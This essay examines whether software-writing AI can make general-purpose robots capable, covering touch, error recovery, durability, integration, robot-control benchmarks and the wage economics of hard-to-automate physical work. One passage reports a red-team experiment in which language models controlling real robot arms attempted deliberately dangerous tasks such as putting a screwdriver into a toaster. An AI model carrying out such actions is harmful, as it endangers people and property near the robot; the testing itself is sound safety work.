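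But people with numb hands or hook prostheses still do most everyday tasks, so perhaps a robot with good cameras and a good enough policy could also manage with little or no sense of touch. The match demonstration partly supports this, because the woman did light the match. She took four times as long, but many of the robots that Rivière and Denain assessed were at least that slow.

But people with numb fingertips or hooks still have some sense of touch. The woman could feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and she had handled matches before her fingertips were numb. A person using a hook can feel forces through the arm. Philipp Beckerle, one of Seminara's co-authors, says in Robohub's *Robots with tact* that people whose fingertips have no feeling can find it very difficult to grasp or manipulate things, so "most tasks" may be too generous. The reply does show that sight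 and experience can replace some touch, though tasks take longer.

Robots have since provided more direct evidence. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI, proposed a "robot Olympics" of chores, some of which he thought would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter using vision alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says that he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

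This seriously weakens the claim that video can't be enough, but it does less to weaken the claim that robots won't soon match human hands. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence succeeded in about 52% of attempts on average across its Olympic tasks, and its key-turning robot was about five times slower than a person. Robots may be able to do a task once without touch but need touch to do it reliably. In July 2025 Knuhtsen and colleagues still placed force-dependent tasks, such as starting a screw on the correct thread, in the research stage, and loosening a corroded nut under a sink is the same kind of task.

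Robot hands are also weak. An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* cites a limit of 9 kg for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kg for the Shadow hand, whose makers call it the world's most advanced five-fingered robotic hand. The article also mentions a robot hand with 17 touch sensors and one from Unitree with 94.

Touch sensors are improving. Sify reports that the F-TAC hand, presented in 2025, has sensors over 70% of its surface and can distinguish details 0.1 millimetres apart. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group fixes a robot hand beside a person's gloved hand so that it copies the person's finger movements and records data from its own touch sensors. This begins to supply the data that Brooks says are missing. Seminara and colleagues say that artificial hands make little use of the many touch sensors already available, which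 suggests that part of the problem is software, although making stronger fingers and a durable skin is a hardware problem.

### Recovery from errors

A robot can do each step of a job very well and still fail at the whole job quite often. Suppose clearing a kitchen table takes 20 steps, one failed step spoils the job, and failures are independent. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of the time. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the job succeeds 98% of the time. A viewer can't tell these two robots apart from a video of one successful attempt.

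A robot can do much better if it notices a failed step and tries again. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same 99% chance of success, only one step in 10,000 fails twice, and the 20-step job succeeds 99.8% of the time. The robot can pick up a dropped towel and continue, but a dropped glass may break. Mistakes are especially hard to fix in cooking because the pan keeps heating while the robot works out what went wrong.

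In a warehouse, the time it takes to recover can matter as much as the failure rate. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that warehouse picking robots from 2015 to 2022 needed about six minutes on average to recover from a failure that required help, because a person had to stop the line, fix the problem and restart it. Suppose a robot picks an item every 10 seconds and each failure stops it for 360 seconds. If a share p of picks fail, the average time per pick is 10 + 360p seconds, so

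share of output lost = 360p / (10 + 360p)

The robot loses about 26% of its output at a 1% failure rate and about 3.5% at a 0.1% rate. An engineer who can't reduce the failure rate could shorten the stoppages instead. Cutting recovery time to 30 seconds would reduce the loss at a 1% failure rate to about 3%.

These calculations assume that every failure needs a person. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the share of failures that do at 40% for the earlier robots. If the same share applied to the robot with a 1% failure rate, and its other failures took no time, it would lose about 13% of its output rather than 26%. Retrying is therefore useful even if it only works some of the time.

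Newer robots seem to be better at recovering from errors. DYNA Robotics ran a napkin-folding robot for 24 hours without human intervention. It folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, so it failed on about five and kept going. Anthropic found that newer language models are also better at recognising when a robot's proposed action will fail. Error recovery is largely a software problem, although a robot without adequate sensors may never notice that it has failed.

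### Durability

A robot that picks an item every 10 seconds for 20 hours a day makes 7,200 picks a day, or about 2.6 million a year. A finger that breaks after 100,000 grasps would last about two weeks. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial use. That is one reason most robot hands are still two parallel jaws that open and close, a design from the 1960s. The German manufacturer Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of these parallel-jaw hands.

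Artificial skin has to survive the same number of grasps. A flexible sensor that works well in the laboratory may wear through when it handles cardboard all day, and Communications of the ACM still lists a durable skin for the whole hand as an open challenge. Batteries are another limit. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, so a site that needs one working all day has to buy several or accept long breaks.

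Progress in hardware can also make better software possible. Engineers tried for years to teach robots to walk by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial and error, but robots with conventional motors tended to break when they made a mistake. Sangbae Kim of MIT developed motors with a controllable springiness that could absorb the shocks. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), he says that learning solved much of the problem of walking on two legs, "but the hardware was the enabler".

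Skild AI's control software can adapt to a jammed motor or even a missing limb, which might let a robot finish its shift. But a technician still has to repair the robot afterwards, and better software won't make a fingertip last longer unless the robot learns to press more gently.

### Fitting robots into workplaces

Even a reliable robot needs a place to work, a way to receive orders and people who know what to do when it stops. For a unique car-welding line added to an existing factory, Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the total integration cost is four to six times the price of the robots. For a standard line, it may be only about 70% of the robots' price. Standardisation therefore reduces the cost by more than a discount on the robots would.

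Installing a picking arm in a warehouse between 2015 and 2022 might cost $90,000 to $180,000, again by the firm's own estimates. The robot also had to exchange information with the warehouse's management software, and a bad update to that software could cost tens of millions of dollars. Some installers avoided the update by using a program that clicked the same buttons a human employee would. Others put the robots in a separate area, where a breakdown couldn't interrupt the rest of the warehouse. AI that writes and tests software could make such connections much cheaper, but it can't do the physical work of installation, such as moving a conveyor belt.

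Whether investing in picking robots paid off depended heavily on what they picked. In an online retailer's warehouse with a wide range of goods, 11 robots did the work of nine people, and it took three and a half years for them to cost less per pick than people. In parcel sorting, ten robots did the work of 23 people and became cheaper just after one year. Parcels suited robots because they are heavy enough to tire people and similar enough that a failed pick often succeeds on another attempt. Amazon excluded a quarter of its catalogue from robot picking because the risk of failure was too high.

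More general robots could avoid some of this work. Four-legged inspection robots can start reliable work at a new site within one to three weeks, because they only have to look at things and need little more than a route and somewhere to charge. A robot that has to handle a factory's tools, doors and machines needs much more preparation, and a mistake can stop production. An hour's stoppage in a car factory can cost $2 million, so managers have good reason to wait until somebody else has tried the robot.

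### From a demonstration to a service

Figure's parcel-sorting video is unusually informative because it shows a full hour without cuts. The humanoid succeeded more than 95% of the time, turning boxes to expose their barcodes and spreading out plastic packages so that a scanner could read them. But it was about four times slower than a person and did not have to handle new kinds of package. Rivière and Denain knew of no robot doing this job commercially when they wrote.

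DYNA's laundry robot is closer to being a commercial service. It folded over 200,000 towels for ten businesses in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. That rate is good enough to sell because the task is simple, the towels are alike, and an employee can refold each of the roughly 2,000 failures in seconds.

A robot service may rely on a lot of human help that customers don't see. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but the company says many unusual situations required teleoperation. Taking a bag of rubbish out of a building took about ten times as long as it would take a person. Even if customers are satisfied with the result, the company still has to pay the remote operators.

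Digit, made by Agility Robotics, has perhaps the strongest commercial record of any humanoid robot. It has moved more than 100,000 storage boxes for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). That figure comes from a company that sells market research, and it is modest. At one box a minute, the work would take about 1,700 hours, slightly less than a year for one full-time employee. Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Digit's contract doesn't refute him, because a customer can pay for a robot that its maker supplies at a loss. Brooks also has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

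Robotaxis have gone further, although a driving mistake can kill someone. They carry paying passengers and have spread widely, but operators still restrict where they drive, and some also use human monitors. Delivery robots are also restricted to small areas of a few cities, and they occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road. Both services became useful before the vehicles could go everywhere, and companies can add each new district when they are ready. A company can't restrict a home robot so easily, because the robot has to work in its owner's kitchen.

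### What better software could remove

Teleoperation is a practical way to separate software problems from hardware problems. If a person can do a job through a robot's own cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough, and better software could in principle do it too. A reader of Inference Magazine makes this argument in a comment, adding that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours. An AI that learned as quickly would not need years of data for each new machine.

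The test is imperfect because teleoperators usually feel little of what the robot touches and can often only open and close its fingers, so a failure may come from the controls rather than the robot's body. Success also doesn't show that the robot would survive a year of the same work. Still, the test suggests that better software could remove much of the shortage of training data, make robots respond faster to contact, and teach them to recover from most harmless mistakes. Such software could also make better use of existing touch sensors and connect robots to a company's computer systems.

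Better software could not make weak fingers strong, keep artificial skin from wearing out or rearrange a factory. AI could help engineers design better parts, but they would still have to build and test them. Even if a new skin lasts in simulation, engineers will want to see it survive a month of hard use before they put it on 10,000 robots.

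## Whether AI that writes software can solve robotics

The argument that leads from automated software to capable robots has four premises:

1. General-purpose robots mostly lack better software rather than better bodies.
2. AI that automates software can produce what they lack.
3. What works in tests and simulators also works on real machines.
4. Enough suitable robot bodies exist, or engineers and AI can design them.

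The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. Even if the argument fails, robotics could be solved another way, for instance if companies paid enough people to record training data. A premise can also hold for one job and fail for another. For example, better software may be enough for a robot to fold towels, but it may need a better hand to loosen a corroded nut.

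### Is the missing piece software?

The teleoperation test suggests that many robot bodies could do more than their current programs allow. Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded in 5% of attempts at an air fryer task, then in 95% after researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The company is describing its own robot and a single task, but better hardware can't explain the improvement.

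However, engineers produce a robot policy by training it rather than writing it line by line. Their training program adjusts billions of numbers until the policy's movements match recorded ones. AI that writes code speeds up work on the training program but not the recording. Suppose that teaching a robot a new job takes ten weeks, four for code and six for recording demonstrations and running trials. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the job still takes 6.4 weeks. For a bigger gain, AI has to reduce the need for recordings and trials, which it could do if it can already supply much of what the robot has to learn, or if it can build simulators good enough for the robot to practise in.

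A shortage of computing power doesn't seem to be holding robots back. The largest models for handling objects typically train with about 1% of the computing power used for frontier AI models in other fields, according to Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation*. Robotics companies could presumably raise the money for more computing power if they had the data or methods to use it.

Better language models haven't automatically produced better robots either. The small language model inside a VLA already reads instructions and identifies objects well enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) therefore describes progress in robotics as only weakly tied to progress in frontier models. But it adds that models above some threshold of ability could bypass the usual approach, either by controlling robots themselves or by greatly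 improving how companies train robot policies. Forecasts that extrapolate from today's robot policies would then underestimate the pace of progress. The essay appeared in August 2026, less than three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made direct control look much more plausible.

### Five ways AI could supply it

| Route | What the AI does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Looks at camera images and chooses every movement | Speed and precision |
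| Writing a controller | Writes a program that turns sensor readings into movements | Foreseeing what the program will meet |
| Reinforcement learning | Sets up the practice environment and the rewards from which a policy learns | Rewarding the right behaviour |
| Supervising a VLA | Gives the VLA instructions and corrects its movements | Knowing when to interfere |
| Building simulators | Creates virtual places and objects for robots to practise with | Finding out where the simulation is wrong |

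A slow model is a serious handicap only if the robot has to wait for it. Under direct control, the model receives an image, chooses a movement, waits for the robot to carry it out and then receives another image, so each delay in the model slows the robot. If the model instead writes a controller or trains a policy in advance, a small program then runs the robot as fast as necessary.

VLAs became fast because developers kept them small. Understanding Robots reports that the largest version of Google's RT-2 had 55 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could give only one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and computes a full second of movement in 73 milliseconds. Astra probably has trillions of parameters. Small models are faster but contain less knowledge about the world and are worse at planning, so there is a good case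 for having a large model supervise a small one.

The idea goes back to April 2022, when Google researchers presented SayCan. Its language model could identify finding a rag as the first step in cleaning up a spill, but other software had to produce the robot's movements, such as picking up the rag, and this turned out to be harder.

Writing controllers is closest to what coding models already do. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, a system in which a language model writes programs for a robot. It did about as well as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a vision-language-action model trained on robot data, on a test with rearranged objects, and better when the researchers reworded the instructions. But according to the article, models fail at robot control without building blocks designed by people. If each new kind of job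 requires new blocks, people will still have to do much of the engineering.

AI that writes code also looks well suited to building simulators. If a robot trips over kerbs, a programmer can add kerbs to the simulation it trains in, and an AI could do the same for thousands of other hazards. Some companies go further and train a "world model", which generates something like an interactive video of a real place. Hindustan Times notes that these models perform poorly in situations outside their training data. An AI can write code to simulate a carpet in minutes, but somebody still has to measure how real carpets grip a robot's foot.

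### The robot dog and the beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much AI helps people who know little about robots. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot. Only one team could use Claude. Each team had a day to make its robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program the team wrote, and finally without anybody steering.

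The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and much of the advice online was wrong. Bad advice led the team without Claude to give up on the easiest method, and the organisers eventually gave that team a hint. But it was faster than the Claude team at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking the robot's position. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

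*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reports a test in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, tried most of the same tasks alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, the model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the other team 361, about 19 and 38 times as long. Opus 4.7 wrote 1,045 lines of code, compared with 10,309 by the team with Claude. The previous summer's model, Opus 4.1, had got stuck connecting to the robot when it worked alone.

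Opus 4.7 still didn't fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but it couldn't correct the ball's course well enough to bring it back. People controlling the robot by hand managed that with some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it automatically. The robot's body was therefore good enough, and the missing part was software that the model failed to write.

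The speed figures come from three runs of the model and two teams of novices, and an experienced roboticist would have connected to the robot much faster than either team. Most of the time saved was in reading documentation and writing code, which language models were already good at. The manufacturer had supplied the software that makes the robot walk. The experiment does support a large saving in the cost of connecting robots to computers, which would matter to anyone installing robots in a factory.

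### Anthropic's tests of robot control

Berman and colleagues tested the harder problem of controlling the robot's movements. For each method of control, they gave the same prompts to twelve models from five developers. Most results come from 35 attempts by each model at each task.

No model could send commands fast enough to balance a legged robot by direct control. That takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could manage only 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while a model generated its next command. Even then, no model got the humanoid to stand up, so speed wasn't the only problem.

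Mistakes matter less with a fixed robot arm because it can't fall over. The researchers used 40 simulated kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on a stove. The models received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors and had to output where the gripper should move next. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of its 200 attempts, or 5.5%. With so few successes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 10%. Newer models did get further before failing, and more often reached and grasped the right object.

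Much of the trouble was in judging positions. The researchers added a small marker that the model could move over the camera image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. With the marker, Mythos Preview succeeded in 16 of 50 attempts across ten of the tasks, up from 3 of 50 without it. Ordinary software can supply that kind of measurement cheaply. A compass reading also helped the walking robots, while coloured maps of distance made little difference.

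The models did better when they wrote programs. Several produced controllers that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stability. But when the robot could start on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet.

For reinforcement learning, each model had four hours, a graphics processor and control over the rewards and the practice environment. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 trained the best policies for making a legged robot stand. On simpler problems, however, nearly all models did worse at training a policy than at writing a controller. Training requires many decisions that depend on one another, and a badly chosen reward can waste the whole session. An exception was a pinball-like game that the researchers invented so that no model could have seen it before. GPT-5.4 trained a policy that played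 it well, although it controlled the flippers poorly using other methods.

Language models got far better results by supervising a VLA than by controlling the robot directly, but mainly because the VLA was good. The VLA was MolmoAct, from the Allen Institute for AI, which completes 86% of the LIBERO tasks on its own, according to Understanding Robots. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model made MolmoAct's results worse. Mythos Preview worsened them more than two older Claude models did because it overrode MolmoAct in cases where MolmoAct would have succeeded.

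The researchers then chose three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Several language models did better, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share, and each model had just 36 attempts. A supervisor helps with tasks the VLA can't do alone but hinders it on tasks it can. Physical Intelligence's model also needs guidance. It can't make toast when simply asked to, but it usually succeeds if someone talks it through opening the toaster and pressing the button. Language models are good at breaking a job into steps like these.

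Anthropic chose the tasks and tested its own models among others. The results are not very favorable to its models, and a competitor's model did better in some of them. The study's age is a more serious limitation, since the newest model it tested has several successors.

### Newer models on real arms

Independent tests since September 2026 show a sharp improvement in direct control. Robocurve, a company that tests AI on robots, asked models to place a block in a bowl. Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded in 5% of attempts and OpenAI's Astra in 95%. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes another Robocurve experiment, in which three models controlled a pair of $2,999 arms. The tasks were deliberately dangerous, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster, but the completion rates also give some indication of skill. Astra completed 60 of its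 97 attempts, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and MolmoAct2, the newer version of the VLA, completed 6 of 71.

Two general models beat a specialised one from the same family as the clear winner on LIBERO. This is probably because MolmoAct was familiar with LIBERO but not with the toaster. A specialised policy does well at tasks it has practised, but a general model can attempt almost anything. That is encouraging for general-purpose robots, which must handle places and objects they haven't seen.

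Specialised policies are becoming more general too. In August 2026 Generalist and Skild both showed models that could learn a task from one human demonstration. Generalist's robot, told to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, removed the paper without being asked. The next day Robocurve got Anthropic's Opus 5 to do the same by direct control, but it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for Generalist's robot. Generalist's chief executive credits his model's performance to the large amount of physical data in its training. If he is right, robotics could become easy without much help from AI that writes software.

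The RoboDojo benchmark, which has 42 simulated tasks, makes the strengths of general models clearer. Astra, which briefly topped its rankings, did very well at arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. The best specialised models showed the opposite pattern. Understanding Robots points out in its article on robot testing that Astra could have missed first place if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks.

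Success also depends on the software between the model and the robot. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. An attempt typically took 16.6 minutes, and the computing cost $164. Robocurve then used OpenAI's coding system Codex to develop tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. With these tools, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, each taking about four minutes and costing $12.72.

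Ten attempts is a small sample, but this is some of the best evidence that software automation can improve robots, because the robot's body and the model stayed the same. The robot still needs about four minutes for a job that a person does in a few seconds, and the computing alone costs about $13 for those four minutes, or around $190 an hour.

Grasping remains a weakness even for newer models. In Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test, the models wrote code, with five practice runs per task, while a separate program kept the robot balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra did best. It completed 61 of 100 attempts and scored 71 out of 100, compared with 46 for the original Astra. But in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. When the testers added a fragile dish and told the models it could break, seven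 of the nine models broke it at least once.

### Where the two-month doubling comes from

In November 2026 The Economist reported that, by one measure it didn't name, the physical abilities of language models connected to robots double every two months. The likely source is *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026), which appeared in October and gives a doubling time of 53.9 days for language models that control robot arms. The subject, number and date match closely, though The Economist hasn't confirmed the source. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which reviews research on direct control, mentions a study that tracks progress over time on physical arms with six RoboDojo tasks, and *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* fits that description.

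The study tested nine models on six tasks and measured how performance improved from July to October 2026. Performance doubled only 2.3 times in those four months, for a total improvement of about 4.9 times. Robocurve's co-founder saw a "huge jump" when Astra came out in the middle of that period. Over so few months, a steady exponential trend is hard to tell apart from one large jump due to a single unusually good model.

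A measure with a maximum can't keep doubling for long. A success rate of 1% that doubled every 53.9 days would reach 100% in about a year and then stop. Going from 90% to 99% raises the success rate by only a tenth but cuts failures by nine-tenths, which may decide whether a warehouse can use the robot. A doubling time measured at low success rates is little help in predicting how long that improvement will take.

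The researchers are fairly cautious. They found that models could do a variety of tasks with real robot arms but weren't precise or efficient enough to finish within a practical number of movements. But the best speed rose 4.4-fold over the period, and the lowest cost fell to less than a sixth of what it had been. If costs kept falling at that rate, the $190 an hour for Astra's bottle task would drop to about $31 in four months and $5 in eight.

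A second group also found rapid progress. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 19.2% of RoboDojo attempts and the later GPT-6.1 Sol completed 37.5%. In the other model families, only the latest generation succeeded at all, so there is no trend to calculate. A fairly small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded where larger, older Qwen models failed. The researchers suspect that what a model trains on matters more for this skill than its size.

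Skill at computer work doesn't guarantee skill with a robot arm. Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, yet it almost always failed to put a block in a bowl. But Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 made its gains in Project Fetch without any concerted effort to improve its robotics. Models may get better at connecting to robots and programming them as they get better at coding in general, while judging where a gripper is may need separate training.

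### Every connected robot as a tool

Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT, thinks models like Astra could matter even if they remain worse than specialised robot software. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) compares robots to the calculators and web browsers that language models already use as tools. A model in a data centre would receive a robot's sensor readings over the internet and send back commands.

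To make a robot intelligent, a company now usually has to choose a model, adapt it to that robot and install a computer that can run it. Under Isola's scheme, a software update that gives the AI access to the robot's sensors and motors might be enough. The same model could then operate a factory arm or a car, and an improvement to the model would reach every connected robot at once. Isola's claim is mainly about how fast intelligence could spread through existing robots, rather than how capable each one would be.

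He acknowledges that the models are slow, that internet connections add delay and that hackers could exploit the connection, but he suspects that engineers can make the systems fast and reliable enough. An arm that sorts samples overnight can wait ten seconds between movements, while a robot carrying hot soup through a busy kitchen can't. Cloud models could therefore take over slow, stationary work well before they take over most physical jobs, provided that computing costs keep falling. Any robot that depends on a cloud model also needs something on board that can stop it safely if the connection drops.

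### From a test to a thousand kitchens

Some evidence suggests that results from tests in simulation carry over to real machines. When Berman and colleagues repeated parts of their study with a real four-legged robot, the models made many of the same mistakes as in simulation. For example, when told to walk up to a table marked with a blue X, they often stopped too early in both settings.

Tests in the real world, however, produced some unexpected failures. Opus 4.6 misjudged a small bin as safely to one side of the robot, then walked the robot into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. A model from xAI detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. No model could walk the robot one full lap of the office corridors, whatever help the researchers gave it.

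Companies with better robots have had similar problems. Fauna Robotics' robot could walk on nearly every surface, but not on one very high-friction, textured carpet, so its engineers bought a lot of carpets. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually bent out of position. A programmer, human or AI, probably wouldn't simulate a bent chip until one had caused a real robot to fail.

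These failures are hard to find because they are rare. The makers of Memo, a home robot, report 778 successful folds across nine types of garment, a 99.1% success rate, which implies about seven failures. They say in Import AI (2026) that the remaining problems include failures that appear only after the robot has run repeatedly in the real world.

Showing that a robot is highly reliable takes a lot of testing. If a robot completes n independent attempts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 successes in a row, or 250 hours at five minutes per attempt. A hundred robots could finish the test in an afternoon, so a company with many robots has a large advantage over one with only a clever program.

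But the attempts also have to be varied. A plumbing robot would learn very little about other people's kitchens from repairing the same pipe 3,000 times, so it would need to work on something closer to 3,000 different sinks. AI can choose the most informative sinks and learn quickly from each failure, but a robot or a person still has to go and look under them.

### Bodies, and AI that can do any remote job

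Many robots exist, but few have humanlike bodies. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made 570,000 robot arms in 2025 and only about 16,000 humanoids. Cheap robots also have physical limits that better software can't entirely remove. In Robocurve's tests with the $2,999 arms, 25 of the 300 trials ended because an arm overheated. Human hands are also still better than robot hands, according to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

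A more ambitious version of the argument, meant to avoid these limits, starts with an AI that can do essentially all remote work. People already fly drones, operate cranes and perform surgery remotely, usually after learning on the job, so an AI with the same abilities should be able to learn to operate machines too. It would also help design better robot bodies. Many jobs don't need a humanoid robot or a human-like hand; a factory can, for example, bolt a screwdriver directly to a robot arm.

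To estimate how much work would still need a body, the argument uses the example of an economy devoted to building more robots and computer chips. This economy includes construction workers, machinists and electricians, but not waiters or teachers. A rough classification based on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, divides its tasks as follows, weighted by the number of people who do them.

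| Kind of task | Share of the work | What the AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible from a computer | about 53% | A computer |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors and access to the controls |
| Inspecting and measuring | 8% | Cameras and instruments |
| Moving about and handling things | 33% | A robot body |

About half of the handling work is in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit the machines. Another third or so is outdoor work such as construction, which is mostly heavy and coarse. The rest, about 6% of all the work, is maintenance and repair, which is the hardest part because every breakdown is different. Engineers could reduce this work too, by designing equipment so that a robot can pull out a broken module and plug in a new one. On this view, robots built with today's knowledge could do all but a few percent of the work. The exceptions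 would mainly be routing floppy cables and working by feel where a camera can't see.

The breakdown is useful because it suggests that robots could matter before they have perfect hands. But the shares depend on judgements about thousands of tasks, and they measure how much labour each task takes rather than how much other work depends on it. A factory that automates 97% of its work still stops if nobody can do the other 3%. People could do that remaining work, so growth might still be rapid, but it would depend on them.

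The argument starts from an AI that can do all remote work, which is a much stronger assumption than an AI that writes code. Such an AI can, almost by definition, operate machines by remote control, so the premise already contains a good part of the conclusion. Defenders of the argument reply that remote work as a whole demands spatial reasoning, physical prediction and quick reactions, and that an AI with those skills would have little left to learn. That is plausible for an AI that can do all remote work, but a program can be excellent at fixing databases without any of these skills. In July 2026, the best AI still failed about 84% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

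The argument also concerns an economy that can rebuild its factories around robots, but most homeowners won't rebuild their kitchens to suit a plumbing robot. Loosening a corroded nut behind a waste trap, where the plumber works partly by touch, is among the few percent of work that would still fall to people under this argument. Robots could therefore transform heavy industry some years before they replace plumbers.

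## Work and wages if robotics stays hard

If robots still can't do physical work such as repairing a kitchen sink, AI could make the people who do it more valuable. Most of what people buy takes both cognitive and physical work. A new heating system, for example, has to be designed and installed. Once AI makes designs almost free, the number of installers limits the number of new systems, and customers have to compete for installers' time. But office workers who lose their jobs may become installers, and installers' pay could fall if enough of them do.

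### Why the scarce input becomes valuable

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slower-improving ones, perhaps including many services, grows. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describing production as a chain in which growth is limited by "weak links", the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

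A small formula shows the effect on wages. Let C be the amount of cognitive work, P the amount of physical work and Y total output, with

Y = 2CP / (C + P)

The elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 0.5, which makes them poor substitutes. In a competitive market, the wage for each kind of work equals the output that one more unit of it would add:

physical wage = 2C² / (C + P)²

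cognitive wage = 2P² / (C + P)²

If C and P both start at 1, output is 1 and both wages are 0.5. Suppose AI raises C to 100. Output rises only to 1.98, because there is still just one unit of physical work. The physical wage rises to 1.96, while the cognitive wage falls to about 0.0002. Physical workers receive 99% of income, up from half.

Even unlimited cognitive work couldn't raise output above 2 in this example. More generally, with an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of an input that starts with a share s of total income multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). If that share is 2%, output rises by only 2%. An AI that automated only programming would therefore benefit plumbers much less than one that automated office work in general.

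Physical workers get a larger share of income when they are hard to replace, but not necessarily the highest wage. The table repeats the example, with C at 100 and P at 1, for different elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Physical wage | Physical workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

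At an elasticity of 1, physical workers get half of a much bigger total, so they earn more than at 0.5. If cognitive work can replace physical work perfectly, their wage doesn't change.

Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use 0.6, which they take from estimates of how easily machines and labour replace each other in American manufacturing. In the example above, increasing the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the limit on output from 2 to 2.83, so even a small error matters.

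Kording and Marinescu also point out that the computer revolution never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, which they take as a sign that extra intelligence runs into physical limits. That fits their view, but the same pattern would have appeared if companies were slow to reorganise around computers.

The elasticity may also rise over time. For example, a video consultation can replace a visit to the doctor, and an architect can design a bathroom with fewer joints that could leak. In Penn Today's *How might AI shape future work wages jobs*, the neuroscientist Kording doubts that this can go very far, because "we kind of need actual stuff".

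The bottleneck could be human decisions rather than physical work. Computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth won't speed up much until the vast majority of weak links are gone. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes how long that will take. It predicts earlier automation, and therefore annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. If that prediction is right, the period in which robotics stays hard may be fairly short.

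A large income for the people who do the remaining work also depends on how much capital there is. Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do and K/L the amount of capital per worker. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula in Aghion and colleagues' chapter becomes

capital's income ÷ workers' income = (a / (1 − a))² ÷ (K/L)

If machines can do half of all tasks and there are ten units of capital per worker, workers receive 91% of income. If machines become able to do 90% of tasks while the amount of capital stays the same, the workers' share falls to 11%. It recovers to half if capital per worker then grows to 81 units, because more machines make automated goods cheaper and people spend a smaller part of their income on them. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but workers still end up with about two-thirds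 of income because the price of the tasks they still do rises enough to offset the shrinking number of those tasks.

### What happens when office workers change jobs

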